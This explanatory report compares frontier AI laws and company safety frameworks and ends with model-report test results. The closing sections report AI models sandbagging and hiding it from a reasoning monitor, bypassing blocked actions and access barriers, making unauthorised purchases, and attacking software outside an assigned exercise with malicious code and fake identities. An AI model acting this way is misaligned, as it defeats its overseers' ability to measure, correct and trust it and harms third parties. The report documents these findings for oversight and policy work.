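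The act does not set a fine for failing to submit the results. The ministry can investigate, order a company to correct the problem, and fine a company that ignores the order. Even the maximum fine would be trivial for a company that can afford such a system, and the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. South Korea's duty is therefore binding but, for now, very weakly enforced.

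Under China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. China has no compute threshold, so a small chatbot company may have to file, while a laboratory that keeps a huge model for its own research does not. The authorities publish a list of registered services but not the assessments. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with visible notices and information embedded in the files, but these labels don't provide information about a model's dangerous abilities.

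China's documents on extreme risks are voluntary, so a Chinese company can decline to report on loss of control without violating them. They include the national AI Safety Governance Framework and a framework for managing frontier risks that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in 2025. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. If a Chinese company offers a powerful model in the EU, however, the AI Act applies to it as it would to an American company.

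### Testing the thresholds

Two invented developers show how much the choice of threshold matters. Alder trained its model with 2×10²⁶ operations and had revenue of $600 million last year. Birch used 3×10²⁵ operations and had revenue of $100 million. Both offer their models in the EU, South Korea and the three American states.

| Law | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Articles 53 and 55 | Articles 53 and 55 |
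| California, New York and Illinois | All duties of a large frontier developer | No duties |
| South Korea's Article 32 | Applies if the system meets the further conditions | Does not apply |
| China's filing rules | Apply only if it offers a relevant public service there | Apply only if it offers a relevant public service there |

Birch has the same EU duties as Alder because its compute is three times the European threshold. It has no duties in the American states because a company below 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier developer there, regardless of its revenue.

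The EU's maximum fine would also take a larger share of Birch's revenue than of Alder's. Three per cent of Birch's revenue last year is $3 million, so the minimum cap of €15 million applies instead, which is more than a seventh of that revenue. Alder's maximum is $18 million, or 3% of its revenue. The Commission could fine either company far less.

Birch could become a frontier developer under the US state laws without training a new model, because those laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original training. This would happen if Birch used more than another 7×10²⁵ operations to improve the same model. It would then have to publish a basic model report and report critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework because it would not be a large frontier developer.

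By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Verification is difficult because a developer usually knows its training compute far better than anyone else does.

### Where one document is enough

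Alder would not need to write a separate public report for every state. California, New York and Illinois all accept a system card as the model report if it contains the required information. One safety framework can also serve all three because their lists of topics are almost identical. For a shared document, Alder would follow the strictest version of each rule. That means describing the framework's methods "in detail", as New York requires, and using Illinois' machine-readable format.

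The EU's model report is harder to combine with California's because the AI Office reads the full report in confidence, while California's is public. A company may remove material from the public version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed material for five years.

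One solution is to write the European report first and publish a redacted version in the United States. Suppose Alder finds that a particular series of prompts defeats its protection against bioweapons requests. It could give the AI Office the details, while the public version might give only the failure rate and say that Alder withheld the prompts for safety reasons. But Alder could not simply send the AI Office its public Californian report, because that report could leave out harmful manipulation, which the EU code covers and California's law does not. The European report is also due before Alder puts the model on the market, while the states allow publication on the day of release.

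Companies have to make some filings separately. A disclosure statement to New York does not register a company in Illinois, and an incident report to Cal OES does not replace a report to the AI Office. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting, although New York would still want copies of the reports. Illinois would accept an equivalent federal regime for more than incident reporting, but only if it included independent audits.

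Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), took this idea further. As introduced in February, it would have treated developers as compliant if they agreed to follow the EU's safety requirements. It would also have protected compliant developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. Accepting EU requirements in this way saves paperwork, but the state then depends on a foreign regulator to notice violations.

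Separate confidential filings also make it hard for any one regulator to spot inconsistencies. A company could describe a risk as minor in New York and serious in Brussels without either office finding out. New York may pass incident reports and summaries of internal risk to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. California's law expressly allows officials to pass on incident reports and whistleblower reports, but does not list summaries of internal risk.

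### Will federal law override the states?

No US federal statute overrides, or pre-empts, these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed statement that conflicting state laws may already be invalid. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

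The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws.

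The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Her outline of 19 November proposes "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but let more protective ones stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January. Trump could also veto the bill.

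Technology companies want a single standard mainly because of cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that conflicting definitions and requirements create uncertainty, and that smaller businesses may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

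Opponents reply that states acted because Congress did not, and that states can respond faster to new risks. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, criticised the proposed federal legislation's three-year limit on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. He argues that courts could then resolve any direct conflicts under ordinary legal principles.

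The industry's argument is weaker for frontier reporting than for AI laws in general. The three states copied most of their definitions from one another, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company with more than $500 million in revenue can probably afford the remaining differences. Schruers' concern about small businesses barely applies here, because these laws exempt anyone who has not trained a very large model.

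Some supporters of state AI regulation want the federal government to handle risks that extend beyond one state. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, even though his own proposal in Utah would require safety protocols and incident reports. The National Governors Association took a similar position on 22 November. It wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks and the states to govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Most of the catastrophic risks in SB 53 are national or international, so this division would favour federal reporting rules for frontier developers.

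Trahan's floor would avoid an immediate choice between state and federal rules, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law required a report within a week of any dangerous escape by an AI agent, while a state required one within 72 hours but only if somebody was hurt. The state's deadline would be shorter, but the federal law would cover more incidents. Unless Congress explains how to compare such laws, a court may have to decide.

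## Safety frameworks: what developers commit to in advance

California, New York and Illinois list the topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover, but the company decides how capable a model may become before it needs stronger protection. Ideally, the company decides this before building the model, because it then has less room to lower its standards just before a profitable release, and outsiders are more likely to notice if it does.

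Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps more than one framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, is voluntary, and the company uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from it. California's fines for breaking a framework probably apply to the documents the companies wrote for the state's law, not to the better-known voluntary ones.

### From a named risk to a decision

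The logic of a framework has five steps. Biological misuse is a convenient example because most companies cover it.

1. The company names a risk, preferably as a concrete scenario. For example, a person with some scientific training uses the model to make and release a dangerous pathogen.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of help at which this scenario becomes a serious concern.
3. It chooses a test. It might ask the model to correct faulty laboratory instructions, or compare how well volunteers plan an experiment with and without the model.
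4. It states which safeguards must be in place once a model reaches the threshold, such as filters that block dangerous answers.
5. It says who decides whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a study from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. It describes the middle steps as an if-then rule that links a measurement of the risk to a measurement of the safeguards. In an invented example, if a model solves more than half of a set of virology problems, its filters must stop at least 99.9% of dangerous requests. If the company can't meet the filter threshold, it should pause development or deployment until it can. It should also explain why the two thresholds together keep the remaining risk acceptable.

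Real frameworks rarely contain such numbers. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, saying that such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. Its staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, which can be hard. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

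OpenAI similarly had to choose safeguards for Astra before it knew whether the model had crossed the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. The company paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. After more tests, it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*.

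Companies also differ in who makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the company's leaders can decide without it. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them. Google DeepMind refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to its framework.

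METR's comparison of twelve frameworks lists several other common elements. One is securing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters. The others are conditions for halting deployment or development, evaluations that try to bring out a model's full capabilities, a schedule for testing, accountability within the company and a procedure for updating the framework. Few companies give a precise schedule. Naver promises a new evaluation every three months or whenever performance has increased sixfold, but most of the twelve don't commit to testing at regular intervals.

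### Biological misuse on three scales

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 thresholds with those in OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November don't include a replacement.

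| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production": significant help for people with a basic technical background in making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "Novel chemical/biological weapons production": the model replaces scarce experts for a well-resourced team that develops a new weapon |
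| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind | "CBRN uplift 1": help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | None |

A model could reach one of the lower thresholds without reaching the others, although they look similar. For example, a model might be able to guide a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen but not help spread it. OpenAI could rate this model High because its definition covers only creating the threat. The model might fall short of Anthropic's threshold, which also requires help with deployment. Google DeepMind would have to consider the graduate's resources rather than education, and estimate how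 much harm the model adds. Its threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, unlike the other two.

The higher thresholds differ even more. Anthropic's describes a model that could substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists on a team with recent PhDs and millions of dollars. The resulting weapon would have to be new and capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical level requires only one expert, or none if the model can do all the work itself. A model that ran an automated laboratory and produced a known, regulated pathogen could therefore be Critical at OpenAI without meeting Anthropic's definition, because the weapon would not be new.

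The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. For its High level, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while for its higher threshold, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline makes sense because otherwise each new model would seem to add little to the one before. But the different years are another reason why nobody can convert a rating from one scale to the other without going back to the tests.

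Anthropic's framework sets out both what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the lower threshold, the company plans to maintain its existing AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters, access controls for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters. It expects these protections to meet its recommendation for the industry, which is that developers have a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

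For new weapons, the recommendation is much more demanding. Even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to steal the model or reliably get past its safeguards. Anthropic says this would probably mean security at around level 4 on a scale by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on how to detect the threat. It says it expects to meet the recommendation for the lower threshold, but does not say so for this one. The recommendations are not promises, and Anthropic has committed to much less than they describe.

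### Misalignment, loss of control and bias

A capability threshold works less well for misalignment, because the danger also depends on what a model tends to do and how much access it has. Anthropic therefore includes usage in its threshold. A system meets the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is autonomous and deceptive enough to plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. For now, Anthropic considers the threshold most relevant to models working inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety.

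Once a system reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to describe the system's abilities, tendencies and monitoring in regular risk reports. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not commit such sabotage. At first, developers could argue that the model lacks the ability. Later they would need evidence from monitoring and behavioural tests, but a model that can recognise a test may manipulate the result.

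A separate threshold covers the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress so much that other dangers arrive before anyone is ready. Anthropic will consider it crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, they would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

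The definition has changed twice since February. Under the July version, a model that greatly speeds up research does not cross the threshold if other factors slow research by as much, keeping overall progress constant. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but a company could depend on AI for most of its research and still be below the threshold.

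OpenAI sets High and Critical levels for AI self-improvement but has no comparable levels for misalignment itself. Its framework identifies several related abilities for study, including autonomous replication, undermining safeguards and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly on a test. Since the attack on Hugging Face, the company has put more emphasis on controls that apply throughout development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

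Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to setting a direct capability threshold for loss of control. It has levels for "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model can understand its situation and evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. The company describes this part as exploratory. The three companies therefore watch for different warning signs: Anthropic for opportunities for sabotage, OpenAI for the ability to improve AI, and Google DeepMind for the ability to evade control.

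Bias falls outside all three sets of thresholds. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI selects risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Bias in recruitment is measurable and can be severe, but it existed before AI, builds up gradually and often has a remedy. Stelling and colleagues criticise OpenAI for not explaining which of its criteria each excluded risk does not meet.

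### What the EU code requires of a framework

The EU's code of practice is more specific than the American laws about how a company must judge its own models. Under Measure 4.1, the company sets and justifies acceptance criteria, the conditions under which it will treat a systemic risk as acceptable. For the four risks on the code's fixed list, including CBRN and loss of control, these criteria must be risk tiers. The company defines the tiers by what a model can do, and may also consider the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. In its framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next tier.

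The company then has to apply the criteria with a safety margin to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, improvements after the test, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a company's unacceptable tier begins at 60% on a virology test, and better prompting has raised its earlier models' scores by up to 10 percentage points. The company should then treat a first score of 50% as if the model had reached the tier.

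Several of the thresholds above do not yet meet this standard. "Significant help" is measurable only if the company specifies a test and a score. Astra has also reached Critical, the top tier of OpenAI's cybersecurity scale. If OpenAI uses the same scale in its EU framework, it needs to add a higher tier.

### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four dimensions, which count equally towards the overall score.

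Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%.

| Dimension | Highest score | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification: finding risks and working out how harm could occur | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
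| Risk analysis and evaluation: deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment: choosing safeguards and checking that they work | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance: assigning decisions, oversight and audits | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |

The peer ceiling is the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve has made on each of the 65 criteria. It would have G42's risk committee (90%), OpenAI's advisory group (90%) and Anthropic's risk officer (75%). The researchers combine the highest scores using the usual weights. Because the four dimensions count equally, the overall ceiling is the average of the four ceilings in the table, (47 + 39 + 54 + 75) ÷ 4 = 53.75, which rounds to 54%. The fifth version of the paper gives this figure; another version gives 51%.

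The ceiling is three times the median, which is good evidence that most companies could promise more, since a competitor has already made each promise. It's weaker evidence that a small company could carry out all of them at once. In some areas, no company has a good answer. All twelve scored 10% or less on looking for entirely new kinds of risk and below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

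The low scores partly reflect the standard, which Stelling and colleagues describe as aspirational. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The standard comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study, and other researchers might choose different criteria or weights. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42's scores are too generous.

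The study scores written commitments, not conduct, so a careful company with a short framework may score worse than a company that ignores its detailed one. xAI promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Such lapses would not affect a company's score in a study like this one. The scores also depend on whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, so a company can score well with a threshold that is far too high.

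Rankings can therefore change with the method. SaferAI placed Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Google DeepMind also ranks higher in the Future of Life Institute's index. Anthropic's score of 34% is out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, including its promise to pause.

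### Why promises to pause became weaker

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, set safeguards for each level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the commitment, describing it as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

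Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, made this promise conditional. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Under the current text, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations:

- It has a significant lead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a similar model. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it still has the lead.
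- It has strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model, or close to having one, has contained the risk. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Both commitments apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so a model could help a team develop a new biological weapon without triggering either. They also do not cover a close race with a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners would probably be strongest. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to doing so.

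Anthropic's main reason is that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a related exception that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

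The other reason is uncertainty. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a future model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough, and that it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. This is a fair argument for changing the safeguards as knowledge improves. It does less to justify weakening the promise to pause, because a company could leave its choice of safeguards open and still promise to pause if it had no convincing argument for safety.

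Stelling and colleagues object to commitments that depend on competitors because each company could cite another's weaker safeguards as a reason to relax its own, lowering standards across the industry. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. If the company relies on such a comparison when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish its analysis of competitors and explain what it did to encourage regulation. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and outsiders will usually know even less. Anthropic said the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers went ahead, had not yet arisen.

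Vague wording can have the same effect as an exception. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. By then, according to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks.

Companies paused some training in 2026, even as their written promises grew weaker. In August OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws partly on TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI later suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said that no security incident had prompted the decision. These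 pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks without a guarantee that others will follow. Anthropic's argument is more persuasive for a pause of a year or more, because a company that stopped for that long could lose its place at the frontier.

OpenAI now wants AI companies to adopt common limits on capability. Under a proposal by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, each company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models exceed a limit. They suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Companies would then share one scale, whereas they use three for biological misuse. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom,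 outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

The EU code currently contains the firmest commitment to stop. Signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, even if a competitor is more reckless. But each company writes its own acceptance criteria and sends its complete framework to the AI Office rather than to the public.

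## Model reports: what is disclosed about a released or internal model

A model report describes how a company applied its safety framework to one model. Even the longest system cards are hard to compare because companies can test for the same danger in ways that give unrelated numbers.

### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a "transparency report" by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A smaller developer has to give only basic product information: the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, describe how far outside evaluators took part, and list the other steps it took under its framework.

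SB 53 sets no particular standard for these contents, so a large developer could arguably comply with a few sentences saying that it assessed biological misuse, that one outside evaluator helped, and that it judged the risk to be low. The main constraint is the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The EU's code of practice calls for much more in its Safety and Security Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. Seven measures set out the report's contents and timing.

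| Measure | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | Describe the model's design, training, abilities and tendencies, and how people use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models |
| 7.2 | Explain why the systemic risks are acceptable, with what safety margin, under what conditions this reasoning would no longer hold, and how the company decided to proceed |
| 7.3 | Document how it identified, analysed and reduced the risks, with test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
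| 7.4 | Include reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or justify not having any |
| 7.5 | Report developments that could change the wider risks, such as written reasoning that people find harder to follow |
| 7.6 | Update the report if its justification may no longer hold, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions |
| 7.7 | Give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report first |

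Measure 7.2 differs most from California's law, because it requires the company to make an argument that someone could later show to be wrong. For example, a company might argue that its model is safe because filters block 99.9% of dangerous requests. It should also state that this argument fails if somebody steals the model's weights or finds a reliable way around the filters. If a hacker then publishes such a method, the company has to update its report.

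Developers can also add to a public card after a release. In September 2026 OpenAI expanded Astra's card with appendices on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

### Tests for biological and cyber misuse

A model's test score depends on which configuration the company tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A low score for Fable 5.1 on a hacking test might therefore show that the safeguards work rather than that the underlying model can't hack.

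A model's score can depend heavily on which safeguards are active during testing. According to Astra's card, OpenAI asked the model to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show an attacker could use a software flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under its normal safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted security defenders. A rival model with a reported score of 50% on the same tasks could look far more or far less dangerous than Astra, depending on which figure a reader used.

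OpenAI ran four tests of whether Astra could give a novice meaningful help with biological misuse, which would put it at the company's High level. It compared the scores with thresholds based mostly on what a strong human expert achieves.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 multiple-choice questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
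| Errors in published laboratory protocols (108 open-ended questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people gain from laboratory work (60 multiple-choice questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 open-ended questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

In the last column, OpenAI counts Astra's refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate. Astra might be able to answer a question it refuses, and someone who got past the refusal might obtain the answer. On the tacit-knowledge test, this adds the equivalent of 16 questions out of 60 and moves Astra from below the threshold to above it. OpenAI concluded that Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds and, as a precaution, treated it as High.

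SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, also tested Astra but left refusals out of its calculation. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20. Its plain score is 60%, OpenAI's method gives 80% and SecureBio's gives 75% (60 out of 80). On the virology test, OpenAI's figures imply a score of about 60% by SecureBio's method. OpenAI reports that SecureBio got 57.8% with a pre-release version of Astra. That is more than five points below OpenAI's 63.11%, and about half of the gap comes from the different treatment of refusals.

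The thresholds can be as debatable as the scores. OpenAI ran four tests of biological prediction for its Critical level, which concerns new biological threats, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four. In one, Astra had to predict how small changes to a human protein called SHP2 affect its function. It scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. OpenAI chose that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that thresholds are difficult to set.

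OpenAI also retired two older tests for this level. In one, a model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI hadn't told the models that only one candidate was right, but some intermediate versions inferred it from a variable whose name included "single_true". Astra scored zero, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Picking one candidate at random would succeed about a fifth of the time, so these scores probably reflect the test's format as well as the models' knowledge of biology.

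A threshold can also change between reports. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objected that Anthropic's card for that model presented a change to its threshold for novel weapons as a clarification. The old threshold covered any model that could significantly help people develop such weapons, while the new one covers only models that could replace scarce experts. Anthropic called the change a revision in its own framework, which is more accurate because the same test results could put a model over the old threshold but not the new one.

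In cybersecurity, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. OpenAI warns that the result may be inflated because the old flaws could have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ends. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

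OpenAI and Irregular, a security company, got different results when they tested Astra, possibly because of differences in elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full abilities. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents to attack a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns hardened targets, so someone with only Irregular's results might have rated Astra lower.

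These tests can also understate a model's ability if it deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide this, a monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fall of the same size on the test with unpublished protocols would have taken Astra's plain score from 48% to about 33%, below the threshold. These results don't show that Astra would underperform without being told to.

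### Tests for alignment

OpenAI reports most of its alignment results as a comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how often each model misbehaved.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retries or bypasses an action that an automatic reviewer has blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
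| Follows improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causes unintended harm in simulated office work, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have learned to pass them specifically. In the office test, the comparison depends on the conditions chosen. Ordinary users get a version of the model with a policy that tells it when to ask for approval. With this policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate falls to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%, which narrows Astra's advantage from more than fivefold to less than threefold.

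The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less reassuring result. It simulated difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software outside the exercise, for example by writing malicious code and inventing identities to persuade developers to accept it. OpenAI reports that this happened in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI's planted target also tests whether Astra stays within its task when it is stuck, but Astra never misbehaved in that test.

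AISI's result also has a weakness, because Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded this, the result is weaker evidence of how it would act in a real environment. But AISI noted that models can also be wrong about this. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies had mistaken parts of a real environment for a simulation before they acted.

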